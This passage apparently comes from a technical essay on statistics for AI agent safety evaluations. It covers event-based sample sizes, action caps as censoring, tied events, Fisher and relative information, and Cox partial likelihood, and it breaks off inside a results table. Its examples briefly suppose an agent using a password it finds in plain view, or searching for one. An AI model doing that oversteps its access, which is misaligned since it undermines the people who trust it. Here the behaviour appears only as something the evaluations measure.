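Neither the number of episodes nor the baseline hazard appears in the formula. An episode that ends without an unsafe event affects the score only by being in the group at risk when other episodes have theirs. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* expresses the same result in terms of precision, giving the variance of the estimated log hazard ratio as about 4 divided by the number of events. *Balancing events, not patients, maximizes power of the logrank test* (Yung, Rufibach and colleagues, 2024) notes that this result lets investigators choose between a fast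 trial with many patients and a slow one with few. A developer can likewise choose between many short episodes and fewer long ones.

The symbol p is the share of subjects in one arm, but CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations*, a help page for researchers, labels it the "event rate in population". The mistake doesn't affect the page's own example, because the event rate there is 0.495 and each arm has a share of 0.5, so both readings give the correct total of 274 subjects. But if 1 episode in 1,000 were unsafe, entering 0.001 for p would raise the number of events needed to detect a halved hazard from 66 to more than 16,000.

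### From events to episodes

The number of episodes needed equals the required number of unsafe events divided by the average probability that an episode has one before the cap. The average is over the two versions, assuming the change works as planned.

If a task never finishes by itself and a safety change halves the unsafe hazard from 0.010 to 0.005 per action, the probability of an unsafe event by action K falls from 1 − e^(−0.010K) to 1 − e^(−0.005K). Detecting this hazard ratio of 0.5 requires 65.35 events before rounding.

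| Cap | Unsafe without the change | Unsafe with it | Average | Episodes needed, both versions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 actions | 22% | 12% | 17% | 386 |
| 50 actions | 39% | 22% | 31% | 213 |
| 100 actions | 63% | 39% | 51% | 128 |

These figures treat time as continuous, as most textbook formulas do. Counting time in whole actions would lower them by about one episode at most. At a cap of 50, the developer should expect about 42 unsafe events without the change and 24 with it.

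The total is only as accurate as the guess about the hazards. If the true hazards were 0.005 and 0.0025, the same 213 episodes would produce about 36 events, and the power would be 55%. Drug trials often avoid this risk by fixing the number of events in advance and following patients until they reach it. Yung and colleagues trace this practice to Schoenfeld's result. A developer can do much the same by starting episodes in pairs, one with each version, until the two versions together have had 66 events. Watching the combined count doesn't bias the comparison, because it doesn't show which version has had more events.

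Developers may know the share of unsafe episodes in an earlier evaluation but not the hazards. A study of people with HIV in Ethiopia, *Association of antiretroviral regimen changes and tuberculosis preventive therapy with all-cause mortality*, started from similar figures. In earlier research, 20.8% of patients on antiretroviral drugs alone had died, and 9.7% of those who also took a drug to prevent tuberculosis. The hazard ratio is ln(1 − 0.208) / ln(1 − 0.097), or 2.28, which is higher than the ratio of the two percentages, 2.14. Schoenfeld's formula then gave about 46 deaths. The average probability of death was 15.25%, so the study needed 302 people, and a 10% allowance for incomplete records raised this to 333.

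### Tasks that finish

Most tasks do end, so suppose both versions also have a completion hazard of 0.02 per action, as in the earlier worked case. Bouke's formula for the cumulative incidence then gives a 26% probability of an unsafe event by action 50 without the change and 14% with it. The average falls from 31% to 20%, so the number of episodes needed rises from 213 to about 323. A continuous-time version in Kohn's *Survival Sample Size* (2023), written for patients who leave a study at a constant rate, gives 325. Longer caps help less than before, because even with no cap the average probability would be only 27%, and the developer would need about 245 episodes.

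*A sample size planning approach that considers both statistical significance and clinical significance* gives the conversion from events to sample size as division by one minus the censored proportion. This is correct if "censored" covers every episode without an unsafe event. But at a cap of 50, the cap stops only about 25% of the episodes in this example. A developer could easily count only these as censored, divide 65.35 by 0.75, and plan 87 episodes instead of 323.

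According to *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints*, the same approach works for both the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution hazard of the Fine-Gray model. The planner needs the matching hazard ratio and the share of subjects expected to have the main event. The choice of hazard can greatly change the number of episodes required. In the earlier case of an agent that learned to hand doubtful tasks to a person, the cause-specific ratio was 1. Its logarithm is zero, so no number of episodes would be enough. The average subdistribution ratio was about 0.68, which requires about 212 events, or roughly 950 episodes. These counts are approximate because the subdistribution ratio drifted during the episode.

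### Rare events

Suppose that only 1 episode in 1,000 is unsafe and the change halves that. The average probability is 0.00075, and 65.35 divided by 0.00075 is about 87,000 episodes. Around 44 of them would be unsafe without the change and 22 with it. The developer has to run all 87,000 to observe these 66 unsafe episodes. An evaluation with 2,000 episodes would produce only one or two unsafe events on average, so the developer would learn almost nothing about the change from it, even if no unsafe events occurred.

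The number of episodes needed grows in proportion as unsafe events become rarer. At one unsafe episode in a million, it would be 87 million. The number also grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Detecting a change that prevents a fifth of unsafe events instead of half, starting from 1 in 1,000, would take about 700,000 episodes.

Longer caps can reduce these totals if the agent keeps working and the hazard persists. So can scenarios that provoke more unsafe events, for example by having the agent come across the password more often. If that raises the probability of an unsafe event from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the number of episodes needed falls from 87,000 to about 870. But the developer has to assume the change being tested has the same relative effect in provocative scenarios as in ordinary ones. A change that stops an agent from using a password in plain view may not stop it from searching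 for one.

### Large effects and Freedman's formula

Schoenfeld's derivation assumes that the effect is close to zero. Yung and colleagues find this "somewhat odd", since planners then enter a specific effect into the resulting formula. The derivation approximates the probability that an event comes from the changed version as p + p(1 − p) × ln HR, where p is that version's share of the runs and HR is the hazard ratio. With equal arms and a hazard ratio of 0.5, the approximation gives 0.327, when the correct value is 0.333. At a ratio of 0.2, it gives 0.098 instead of 0.167. Because the approximation overstates the expected difference between the versions, the formula gives too small a number of required events.

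The statistician L. S. Freedman had published an alternative in 1982 that avoids this approximation. It assumes instead that the two versions always have the same number of episodes at risk. The changed version's share of events is then HR / (1 + HR), or one third if the change halves the hazard. *Simple Survival End Point Calculator* (2026) writes out the result:

D = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [(1 + HR) / (1 − HR)]²

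Freedman's formula gives 71, 253 and 636 events for hazard ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, while Schoenfeld's gives 66, 247 and 631. The two nearly agree for small effects, but at a ratio of 0.2 Freedman's gives 18 and Schoenfeld's gives 13. Freedman's assumption isn't quite right either, because unsafe events remove unchanged episodes from the group at risk faster than changed ones.

A second problem is the variance. Lee (2026) points out in *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld's sample size formula for the Cox proportional hazards model* (*Statistical Methods in Medical Research*) that the classical derivation calculates the information in the data as if the treatment had no effect. Lee instead derives the sample size from the Wald test, which divides the estimated log hazard ratio by its standard error. If the change works, events are no longer split evenly between the versions, and an uneven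 split provides less information about the hazard ratio.

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes*, cite Lee on the inaccuracy for large effects and give a simple correction. They replace p, the changed version's share of episodes, with its expected share of events. The number of episodes is then

N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [1/(r × d₁) + 1/((1 − r) × d₀)] / (ln HR)²

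where r is the share of episodes with the change, and d₁ and d₀ are the probabilities of an unsafe event with and without it. Earlier statisticians had derived the same expression for constant hazards, but Yang and colleagues show that a Cox analysis does not need that restriction. For the halved hazard with equal arms, the three formulas compare as follows.

| Case | Schoenfeld | Freedman | Yang and colleagues |
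|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 25 actions | 386 | 418 | 426 |
| Cap of 50 actions | 213 | 230 | 231 |
| Cap of 100 actions | 128 | 138 | 135 |
| 1 in 1,000 unsafe | 87,000 | 94,000 | 98,000 |

The correction is largest for rare events, at 12.5%. By Yang and colleagues' formula, 87,000 episodes would give about 75% power instead of 80%. The 2026 paper *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the risk in each group by a fixed time. Its variance reduces to Schoenfeld's only if the two risks are fairly small and nearly equal.

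For smaller effects, the choice of formula hardly matters. In gsDesign's comparison for a hazard ratio of 0.7 and 90% power, Schoenfeld's formula gives 331 events. Lachin and Foulkes's method, which uses one variance for no effect and another for the planned effect, gives 330. Since a developer seldom knows the hazards to within 10%, it is simplest to use Schoenfeld's formula for a first estimate and Yang and colleagues' formula for the final number.

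### Very few events

All these formulas treat the score or the estimate as normally distributed, which requires a reasonably large number of events. The *Sample Size Calculator* from NIVEDI, an Indian veterinary research institute, describes Schoenfeld's formula as accurate when the required number of events is in the dozens or more, and unreliable when it is very small.

Schoenfeld's formula can give too few events when the expected effect of a safety change is large. Suppose that unsafe events are rare and the developer expects the change to prevent 80% of them, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 0.2. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the formula gives 13 events. If the change did nothing, each event would be equally likely to come from either version, so an exact test shows a significant improvement only if at most two of the 13 come from the changed version. With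 a hazard ratio of 0.2, each event has a one-in-six chance of coming from that version, and the probability of two or fewer is 63%. The test's actual power is therefore 63%, not the planned 80%.

Simulation works better for such small numbers. The planner generates thousands of artificial evaluations with the assumed hazards and cap, applies the intended test to each and counts how often the result is significant. The R function *lrschoenfeld* can adjust Schoenfeld's number of events in this way. A developer can also write a short script, which can include completions, token caps and anything else the formulas leave out.

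### Unequal arms and unequal caps

Equal numbers of episodes in each arm are the safest choice. Yang and colleagues simulated trials in which 10% of the control group and 30% of the treated group dropped out, planning each for 80% power. With equal arms and a hazard ratio of 0.4, Schoenfeld's formula gave 72 patients, and the actual power was 78%. With only a third of the patients in the treated group, it gave 73 patients, and the power fell to 69%. With two thirds in the treated group, it gave 92 patients, and the power rose to 86%, although 82 patients would have been enough.

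A developer who already has thousands of logs from the old version can compare them with a smaller set of new episodes. This saves running new episodes of the unchanged agent, but the old logs cannot make up for a shortage of unsafe events in the new version. Suppose that unsafe events are rare and there are nine old episodes for each new one. By Schoenfeld's formula, detecting a halved hazard then takes 182 events. But only about one event in 19 would come from the new version, and Yang and colleagues' correction raises the requirement to 328.

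Yung and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of events, power is highest when both arms contribute the same number of events. This would mean running more episodes of the safer version, but the gain is small. In their most extreme case, with a hazard ratio of 0.5 and events in half of the patients, using arms of equal size lowered power by about two percentage points. In the example with 1 unsafe episode in 1,000, the best split would put 59% of episodes in the changed version and require about 3% fewer episodes in total.

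Unequal caps are more dangerous because they can make the calculation give too few episodes. Suppose the safety change makes the agent deliberate twice as long before each action, so that a token cap stops it at action 25 while the unchanged agent reaches action 50. With the halved hazard, 39% of unchanged episodes and 12% of changed ones would have an unsafe event before the cap. Dividing Schoenfeld's 65.35 events by the average of these percentages gives 256 episodes. But after action 25, every episode still at risk belongs to the unchanged version, so the share p and the product p(1 − p) are both zero, and later events contribute nothing to the comparison. The developer therefore needs as many episodes as if both versions were capped at 25 actions, which is 386 by the same formula.

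Yang and colleagues' formula allows for different event probabilities, but it doesn't solve this problem because it treats the changed version's expected share of events as constant over time. It gives 362 episodes here, compared with 426 for a shared cap of 25. The simplification matters little with equal arms and no early losses, where Yang and colleagues calculate that it understates the variance by at most 3.1%, even at a hazard ratio of 0.2. Under a token cap, a developer should first check how many actions each version takes before the cap and count only the events that occur while both versions are still running.

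Even then, the calculation assumes proportional hazards and independent episodes, and repeated runs of one scenario may not be independent.

### Several events at the same action

Statisticians developed the log-rank test and the Cox model for continuous time, in which no two events happen at the same moment. Agents act in whole steps, so ties between events in different episodes are common. With 213 episodes and the halved hazard, a developer should expect 1.6 unsafe events at action 1 alone.

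The log-rank test treats tied events as draws without replacement from the episodes at risk. Suppose d of the n episodes at risk have the event at the same action, and p is the changed version's share of those n episodes. The expected number of events in the changed version is then d × p, and the variance is d × p(1 − p) × (n − d)/(n − 1). The last factor corrects for drawing without replacement. With two events among 213 episodes, it is 211/212, which lowers the variance by half a percent, so the planner can ignore it. In Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow game, where 6.2% of agents took the smaller reward at the first step, the factor would lower the variance at that step by about 6%.

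The Cox model also needs a rule for ties. Breslow's method, the simplest, keeps all the tied episodes in the group at risk for each tied event, which pulls the estimated hazard ratio towards 1 when there are many ties. Efron's method removes the tied episodes gradually and is usually more accurate. Software often offers both, and the difference between them is negligible at hazards of 0.01 per action.

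When hazards are high, the meaning of "hazard ratio" depends on the model. Suppose a change lowers the probability of an unsafe event at a given action from 50% to 25%. The ratio of the probabilities is 0.50. The ratio of the underlying continuous hazards, which a Cox model aims to estimate, is ln(0.75)/ln(0.50), or 0.42. A logistic regression with one row per episode and action estimates the odds ratio, which is 0.33. If the change lowers the probability from 1% to 0.5%, all three ratios are within 0.003 of 0.50, and any of them is accurate enough for planning.

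## The fraction of missing information

A developer who has run an agent under a cap of 50 actions may want to know how much information was lost because of the cap. Statisticians express this loss as a percentage, called the fraction of missing information. They calculate it using a measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, usually Fisher information.

### Fisher information

The likelihood of a hazard is the probability of the observed data if that hazard were true. If the data are far more probable under a hazard of 0.010 than under 0.008 or 0.012, the logarithm of the likelihood has a sharp peak at 0.010, and the data determine the hazard well. If the peak is almost flat, many hazards fit the data about equally well.

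Fisher information measures how sharp the peak is. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a paper on particle physics, gives the standard definition:

I(θ) = E[(∂/∂θ log p(x|θ))²]

Here θ is the unknown parameter, x is the data, p(x|θ) is the probability of the data for a given θ, and E is the average over all possible data. The derivative is the slope of the log-likelihood, and statisticians call it the score. At the true value of θ the score averages zero, so its average square is also its variance.

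The log-rank score, for example, is the slope of the Cox model's log-likelihood at a hazard ratio of 1. With equal arms, each unsafe event adds 1/4 to the score's variance and so contributes a quarter of a unit of Fisher information about the log hazard ratio. Detecting a halved hazard with 80% power takes 16.3 units, which gives Schoenfeld's 66 events.

Information from independent episodes adds up, so doubling the number of episodes doubles the information. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is about 1 divided by the information. Halving the standard error therefore requires four times the information.

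### Complete, observed and missing

The complete data are what the log would contain if no cap had interfered, and the observed data are what it does contain. The probability of the complete data is the probability of the observed part multiplied by the probability of the rest given the observed part. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Fisher information equals the average downward curvature of the log-likelihood, and curvatures add, so

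I_complete = I_observed + I_missing

*A Latent-Variable Formulation of the Poisson Canonical Polyadic Tensor Model* (2025) calls this the missing information principle and credits it to a 1972 paper by Orchard and Woodbury. The missing term is the information the unseen part would add to what the observed part already provides. Relative information is I_observed / I_complete, and the fraction of missing information is 1 minus this ratio.

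Because information grows in proportion to the number of episodes, relative information converts directly into a sample size:

episodes needed = episodes needed with complete data / relative information

Zheng and Lo (2008) use the same conversion in a *Comment* on genetic studies. If the data contain 80% of the complete information, filling in all the missing values adds as much information as recruiting 25% more people.

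### A constant hazard under a cap

The calculation is short if the hazard is a constant λ and every episode ends at either an unsafe event or the cap K. Let t be the last action observed and δ the censoring indicator (1 for an unsafe event, 0 for a cap). If we treat time as continuous, the log-likelihood of one episode is δ ln λ − λt.

Since hazard ratios add to or subtract from the log hazard, the useful parameter is ln λ. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ln λ is δ − λt, which is again observed minus expected events. The downward curvature is λt, and its average is λ times the mean observed length of an episode. Under the cap, that mean length is (1 − e^(−λK))/λ, so

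I_observed = 1 − e^(−λK)

Without a cap, the mean episode length is 1/λ and the information per episode is exactly 1, so the missing part must be e^(−λK). A direct argument gives the same result. The cap stops a share e^(−λK) of the episodes. Because the hazard is constant, the remaining length of a truncated episode has the same distribution as the length of a new one, so each truncated episode is missing one full unit of information.

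The relative information, 1 − e^(−λK), is also the probability that a run has an unsafe event before the cap. This is why the earlier sample sizes were the required number of events divided by that probability.

Truncated episodes still affect the hazard estimate. According to *Exact and approximate inferences for an exponential mean*, the best estimate of the mean time to an event is the total observed time divided by the number of events. Suppose 40 of 100 episodes end in an unsafe event, after 25 actions on average, and the other 60 reach the cap of 50 actions. The total observed time is 40 × 25 + 60 × 50 = 4,000 actions, so the estimated mean time to an event is 4,000 / 40 = 100 actions and the estimated hazard is 0.01 per action.

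The EM algorithm reaches the same estimate by repeatedly filling in the missing data. If the first guess for the mean time is 50 actions, each of the 60 truncated episodes would have run for another 50, which brings the total to 7,000 actions and the mean to 70. Using 70 as the next guess gives 82, then 89, and so on towards 100. The error shrinks from 50 to 30 to 18 to 11, so each round leaves 60% of it, which is also the fraction of missing information in these data. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) gives the general rule that the algorithm converges more slowly as the ratio of missing to complete information rises.

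### One data set, three answers

The fraction of missing information depends on what the developer counts as complete data. For a true hazard of 0.01 and a cap of 50, the same set of episodes gives three different percentages.

| Question | Complete data | Relative information | Missing | Capped episodes worth 100 complete ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the hazard? | Unlimited runs | 39% | 61% | 254 |
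| What is the hazard? | Runs with a cap of 100 | 62% | 38% | 161 |
| How often is the agent unsafe within 50 actions? | Runs with a cap of 50 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The 62% is 0.39 divided by 0.63, where 0.63 is the information under a cap of 100. In the last row, nothing is missing because truncated episodes have a known outcome. A fraction of missing information is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the estimand and the complete data.

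The figures of 61% and 38% also assume that the hazard is the same before and after action 50. Under that assumption, the early actions provide information about the later ones, so extra capped episodes can make up for the loss. If the later hazard is a separate unknown, capped episodes contain no information about it, so the relative information is zero and no number of them would be enough.

A cap loses less information when agents finish their tasks. In the earlier case with a completion hazard of 0.02, the probability of an unsafe event was 26% under this cap and 33% without one. The relative information about the unsafe hazard is therefore about 78%, so about 22% is missing, which equals the share of episodes that the cap stops. A developer who used the 61% from the simpler case would greatly overestimate how much information longer runs would add.

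An evaluator can also lose information by recording whether an unsafe event happened but not when. Gertsbakh (1995), in *On the Fisher information in type-I censored and quantal response data*, proved that event times under a fixed cut-off hold at least as much information as yes-or-no outcomes when the model has a single parameter. But the gain is small if the cut-off comes before the mean event time. For example, a constant hazard of 0.01 per action gives a mean of 100 actions. With a cut-off at 50 actions, yes-or-no outcomes keep 98% of the information in the event times, compared with 92% at 100 actions and 72% at 200.

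### Why a test needs its own measures

Fisher information suits a developer who wants to estimate a hazard. But someone testing whether a safety change works is comparing two hypotheses, and the amount of missing information may depend on which one is true. Under a cap of 50, episodes of the changed version retain 39% of their complete information if the change does nothing, but only 22% if it halves the hazard, because fewer of them reach an unsafe event.

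In *Quantifying the Fraction of Missing Information for Hypothesis Testing*, Nicolae, Meng and Kong (2008) developed measures of how much information is missing when testing a hypothesis. They worked on genetic studies, where researchers often know only part of what each person inherited. They point out that many tests come without a full statistical model. Without a model that connects the missing data to the observed data, the amount of missing information has no definite value.

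Nicolae and colleagues' simplest example tests whether a coin lands heads with probability p₀. The researcher planned n flips but saw only n₀, and which flips went missing had nothing to do with the results. The relative information is then n₀/n. They recover this number by filling in the unseen flips in two different ways and treating them as real.

Suppose the researcher planned 200 flips to test whether a coin is fair and saw 100, 60 of them heads. Sixty heads is 2 standard deviations above the 50 expected from a fair coin.

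- Filling in the other 100 flips at the observed rate gives 120 heads in 200, which is 2.83 standard deviations from fair. This exaggerates the evidence, and (2/2.83)² = 0.5.
- Filling them in as if the coin were fair gives 110 heads in 200, which is 1.41 standard deviations from fair. This understates the evidence, and (1.41/2)² = 0.5.

The paper stresses that neither method is a sound way to run the test, but the size of the error in each case shows the relative information.

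The same approach works for comparing two groups. In another example from the paper, a genetic variant accounts for 300 of 500 gene copies in patients and 250 of 500 in controls, which gives a test statistic of 10.12. If each group had another 500 unmeasured copies, filling them in at each group's own rate would raise the statistic to 20.24, while filling them in at the common rate would lower it to 5.05. Both results again imply a relative information of about 50%.

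### Two measures built on the likelihood ratio

The general version replaces standard deviations with the log-likelihood ratio. Write L(θ₁, θ₀ | data) for the logarithm of the likelihood of θ₁ divided by the likelihood of θ₀. A positive value favours θ₁. Splitting the complete data into an observed part and the rest gives an identity:

L(θ₁, θ₀ | complete) = L(θ₁, θ₀ | observed) + log [p(rest | observed, θ₁) / p(rest | observed, θ₀)]

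The last term is unknown, but we know the sign of its average over the possible missing data under each hypothesis. If θ₁ is true, the average is positive or zero, so the complete data should on average strengthen the evidence for θ₁. If θ₀ is true, it is negative or zero, so the complete data should on average weaken that evidence. The size of this average is the Kullback-Leibler information, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish one hypothesis from another.

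Each case leads to a measure. Let θ₀ be the value under the null hypothesis, which is usually that the change has no effect, and let θ̂ be the best estimate from the observed data. The measure under the alternative assumes that θ̂ is the truth:

RI₁ = L(θ̂, θ₀ | observed) / E[L(θ̂, θ₀ | complete) | observed, θ̂]

The measure under the null assumes that θ₀ is the truth and looks for the θ that the filled-in data would favour most:

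RI₀ = max over θ of E[L(θ, θ₀ | complete) | observed, θ₀] / L(θ̂, θ₀ | observed)

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. An RI₁ of 0.5 means that the complete data would be expected to double the log-likelihood ratio. An RI₀ of 0.5 means that the complete data would be expected to halve that ratio if the null hypothesis were true. When the estimate is close to the null value, both measures approach the ratio of observed to complete Fisher information.

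The 100 capped episodes described earlier show how the measures work for an agent. They had 40 unsafe events in 4,000 actions, so the estimated hazard is 0.01 per action. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the data rule out a hazard of 0.02. The observed log-likelihood ratio in favour of 0.01 over 0.02 is 12.3.

For RI₁, each of the 60 truncated episodes runs for another 100 actions on average, as it would at a hazard of 0.01. This makes 100 events in 10,000 actions and a log-likelihood ratio of 30.7, so RI₁ is 12.3/30.7, or 40%. For RI₀, each truncated episode runs for another 50 actions on average, as it would at a hazard of 0.02. This makes 100 events in 7,000 actions, so the best-fitting hazard is now 0.0143. The log-likelihood ratio is 6.4, and RI₀ is 6.4/12.3, or 52%.

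In this model RI₁ always equals the share of episodes with an unsafe event, whichever hazard the developer tests against. RI₀ depends on that hazard, and for the same episodes it would be 30% against a hazard of 0.005. Nicolae and colleagues warn that RI₀ can be very misleading when the truth is far from the null. Their example is a sample from a normal distribution with unknown variance. If half the sample is missing, RI₁ is 50% whatever the data. By their formula, RI₀ is 39% when the observed mean is one standard deviation from the null value, and it falls towards zero as the distance grows.

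RI₀ depends less on the assumed alternative, so it is a useful check on RI₁. If the two are close, the developer can use either. If they are far apart, the null probably describes the data poorly, and RI₁ is the better choice as long as the model is credible.

### More markers or more families

Nicolae and colleagues applied the measures to a linkage study of inflammatory bowel disease in 127 families. Linkage studies look for stretches of a chromosome that affected relatives share more often than chance would predict. Researchers cannot see directly which grandparent each stretch came from, so they infer it from markers, positions where people's DNA tends to differ. They can get more information by testing more markers in the same families, which fills in missing data, or by recruiting new families.

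At the strongest point on chromosome 22, both RI₁ and RI₀ were about 90%, so complete knowledge of the inheritance would raise the evidence score by only about 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). GENEHUNTER, a widely used program, calculated about 70% for the same point, which implies a gain of more than 40%. A team that relied on the program might pay for more markers, but by the paper's measure this would hardly change the result, and recruiting more families would strengthen the evidence more.

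The program's figure comes from entropy, which here measures uncertainty about everything family members inherited, while the test uses only what affected relatives share. The figure can also be too high, for example when a family has plenty of data on healthy members and little on sick ones. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by judging truncated runs on how much of each task remained. If the agent can use the password only in its first ten actions, a run stopped at action 50 is missing most of the task but almost none of the information about whether the agent uses the password.

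Two tests on the same data can have different fractions of missing information. A diabetes study in the paper included 1,021 patients and 4,273 controls, and about 3.5% of the genetic readings were missing. The study made all six pairwise comparisons among four combinations of two neighbouring variants. The relative information was close to 100% for the comparison between the two most common combinations, but the other five comparisons had lost substantially more information.

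Chang, Chen and colleagues (2008) obtained a less convincing contrast in their *Comment* on the paper. They simulated an infectious disease in 20 households. The researchers knew when people stopped being infectious, but they knew when people caught the disease only for the first case in each household. A Bayesian version of the measure gave a relative information of 80% when the missing data were the infection times and 29% when they were four additional households. But 20 households out of 24 should hold about 83% of the information by simple proportion. In their reply, *Rejoinder*, Nicolae, Meng and Kong (2008) call the sharp difference a surprise and suspect a problem with the measure or the computation. Simple proportion is also a useful check for agent evaluations when the missing data are additional episodes of the same kind.

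### When less data seems to hold more

Relative information makes sense only if the method of analysis uses its data well. Otherwise, additional data can make the results worse, and the smaller data set then appears to hold more than 100% of the information in the larger one. Nicolae and colleagues therefore require the test to be optimal in some sense under a stated model.

Meng and Xie (2012) give an extreme example in *I Got More Data, My Model Is More Refined*. They estimate the slope of a line from 100 observations, the later of which are much noisier. Ordinary least squares gives every squared error the same weight, and the variance of its estimate rises almost 19-fold, from 0.0214 with the first 64 observations to 0.4049 with all 100. Maximum likelihood gives noisy observations less weight, and its variance with all 100 is 0.01.

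Meng and Xie call a method self-efficient if its estimate from all the data is at least as accurate as any weighted average of that estimate and the method's estimate from part of the data. Least squares doesn't meet this condition here, but maximum likelihood does in large samples if the model is correct.

An agent evaluation can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer estimates the log hazard ratio in one scenario from 100 unsafe events, which gives a variance of about 4/100, or 0.04. A second scenario has only 8 events and a variance of 0.5. If the true ratio is the same in both, a plain average of the two estimates has a variance of (0.04 + 0.5)/4, or 0.135, more than three times the variance from the first scenario alone. Weighting each estimate by its number of events reduces the variance to 0.037, slightly below the first scenario's 0.04.

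The log-rank test is efficient under proportional hazards. But if a safety change works only in the first 20 actions, later events add only noise to the test, and a shorter cap could give more power. Even in the Cox model, which assumes proportional hazards, Doss found data sets in which RI₁ exceeded 1. The model's partial likelihood uses only part of the data.

### How far the actual gain can differ from the average

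RI₁ gives an expected gain, and Zheng and Lo object that the actual gain can be very different. They return to the example of testing whether a coin is fair after seeing 800 of 1,000 flips. The relative information is 80%, so the complete data should multiply the log-likelihood ratio by 1.25 on average. But the actual factor is random because it depends on the 200 unseen flips. Zheng and Lo derive the factor's standard deviation, which gives the following results for three possible outcomes of the first 800 flips.

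| Heads in 800 flips | Log-likelihood ratio so far | Expected factor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| 440 | 4.0 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 520 | 36.6 | 1.25 | 0.11 |

With 440 heads, there is about a one-in-four chance that the remaining flips would weaken the evidence, even if the coin's true probability of heads is 55%. The ratio varies most when the evidence so far is weak, because its denominator is then small. In Zheng and Lo's plots for a true probability of 0.55, some factors are as high as 13. Zheng and Lo recommend that researchers planning a follow-up study consider the standard deviation as well as the average.

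In the *Rejoinder*, Nicolae and colleagues accept that the result of a follow-up can differ considerably from the prediction. But they point out that RI₁ compares the same two parameter values before and after the missing data arrive. In practice, researchers would estimate the parameter again from the complete data. The average factor is then no longer exactly 1/RI₁, and comparing the strength of evidence becomes harder because the peak of the likelihood has moved. Zheng and Lo's standard deviation also holds the alternative fixed, so it does not exactly measure the variation researchers would see. Nicolae and colleagues do not settle which version is most useful.

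For the coin with 440 heads, this correction would raise the average factor only from 1.25 to about 1.27, a small change beside the standard deviation of 0.35. Zheng and Lo's objection therefore still applies to a developer who has a borderline result and is considering continuing the truncated episodes. The expected gain may be 25%, but the actual result could easily be weaker than before. For a developer planning a new evaluation, the average is the right quantity, because a power calculation already allows for chance variation.

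All these measures are also less reliable with few events. Nicolae and colleagues note that even a large study can have this problem, as when thousands of people include only a few carriers of a rare variant. So can an evaluation of 10,000 episodes with four unsafe events. For such cases, Nicolae and colleagues propose Bayesian measures, which compare how much the likelihood ratio varies across plausible parameter values given the observed data with how much it would vary given the complete data. The results depend on the prior distribution, which describes what the researcher considers plausible in advance. In a test on 21 families, a narrow prior centred on the estimate gave values that were much too low. They leave the choice of a general-purpose prior as an open problem.

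## Measuring the loss in a Cox model

A developer who compares two versions of an agent with a Cox model may want to know how much information about the hazard ratio was lost because of the cap. Nicolae and colleagues' measure RI₁ requires a likelihood, but the Cox model doesn't specify the baseline hazard, so analysts usually use only the partial likelihood. Doss calculated RI₁ from the partial likelihood and got results that could not be right. His alternative measure works better, and with one change it suits agent runs that all stop at the same cap.

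### The trial designer's choice

Doss considers someone planning a second trial, hoping for stronger evidence than the first gave. The designer can recruit more patients, which is expensive, or reduce the censoring. Reducing it means spending more to keep track of patients or waiting longer after recruitment ends, and a longer wait delays results that could help other patients. The better choice depends on how much information censoring has removed. Most methods of the time first projected the variance of the treatment effect without censoring and then corrected it, often by assuming constant hazards. Doss wanted a measure that did not need this assumption.

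### Which episode failed, among those at risk

The partial likelihood is a product with one factor per event. Each factor is the probability that the event happened to the episode that had it, given that it happened to one of the episodes at risk. The six invented episodes from the start include three unsafe events, so their partial likelihood has three factors. In the table, r is the hazard ratio.

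| Action | At risk without the change | At risk with the change | Version that failed | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | without | 1 / (3 + 3r) |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | without | 1 / (2 + 3r) |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | with | r / (1 + 2r) |

The product of the three factors is highest at r = 0.34, which is the Cox estimate. That maximum is only 1.5 times the value at r = 1 (no effect), so these data are very weak evidence of an effect.

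The baseline hazard is absent from the table because it cancels. At action 5, each unchanged episode has the hazard h₀(5) and each changed one has r × h₀(5), so dividing one episode's hazard by the total removes h₀(5). *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood* (Ohigashi, Orihara and Sugasawa, 2026) describes the result as a series of selections from a shrinking group, which is also how statisticians model rankings of competitors. The product therefore depends on the order of events, not their times. If the three events had come at actions 6, 11 and 39, the estimate would still be 0.34.

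The full likelihood has further factors for when the events happened and how long the episodes went without an event. According to *Semiparametric fiducial inference for Cox models* (2024), ignoring these factors loses little precision about the hazard ratio as long as the analyst makes no smoothness assumptions about the baseline hazard. *Survival of the fittest Cox model* (2025) notes that the partial likelihood is also a profile likelihood. For each hazard ratio, it is proportional to the highest full likelihood that any baseline hazard could produce. So it was reasonable for Doss to treat the partial likelihood as an ordinary likelihood.

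### Twenty-three leukaemia patients

Doss tested RI₁ on a small data set about leukaemia. Eleven patients had a new treatment, and four of their survival times are censored. Twelve had the standard treatment, with one censored time. He also made two altered versions for which he knew roughly what the answer should be:

- *All events, plus 23 empty records.* Doss relabelled the five censored times as deaths, so that the original 23 records were complete. He then added 23 patients censored at time zero, 11 on the new treatment and 12 on the standard one.
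- *Original data, plus 23 empty records.* He added the same 23 patients but left the five censored times as they were.

A patient censored at time zero joins the trial but leaves before anyone observes anything. The equivalent in an agent evaluation is an episode whose test server crashes before the first action. The log has a row for the episode, but it contains no information about the agent. With 23 complete records and 23 empty ones, the relative information should be one half, as when a researcher sees 100 of 200 planned coin flips. It should be lower still when five of the original records are also incomplete.

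Doss ran 5,000 simulations for each version. The table gives his results for RI₁ and for RI_W, the measure he proposed instead, with 99% confidence intervals for the simulation error.

| Measure | Original data | All events, plus 23 empty records | Original data, plus 23 empty records |
|---|---|---|---|
| RI₁ | 0.987 (0.976 to 0.999) | 0.552 (0.538 to 0.567) | 0.694 (0.675 to 0.714) |
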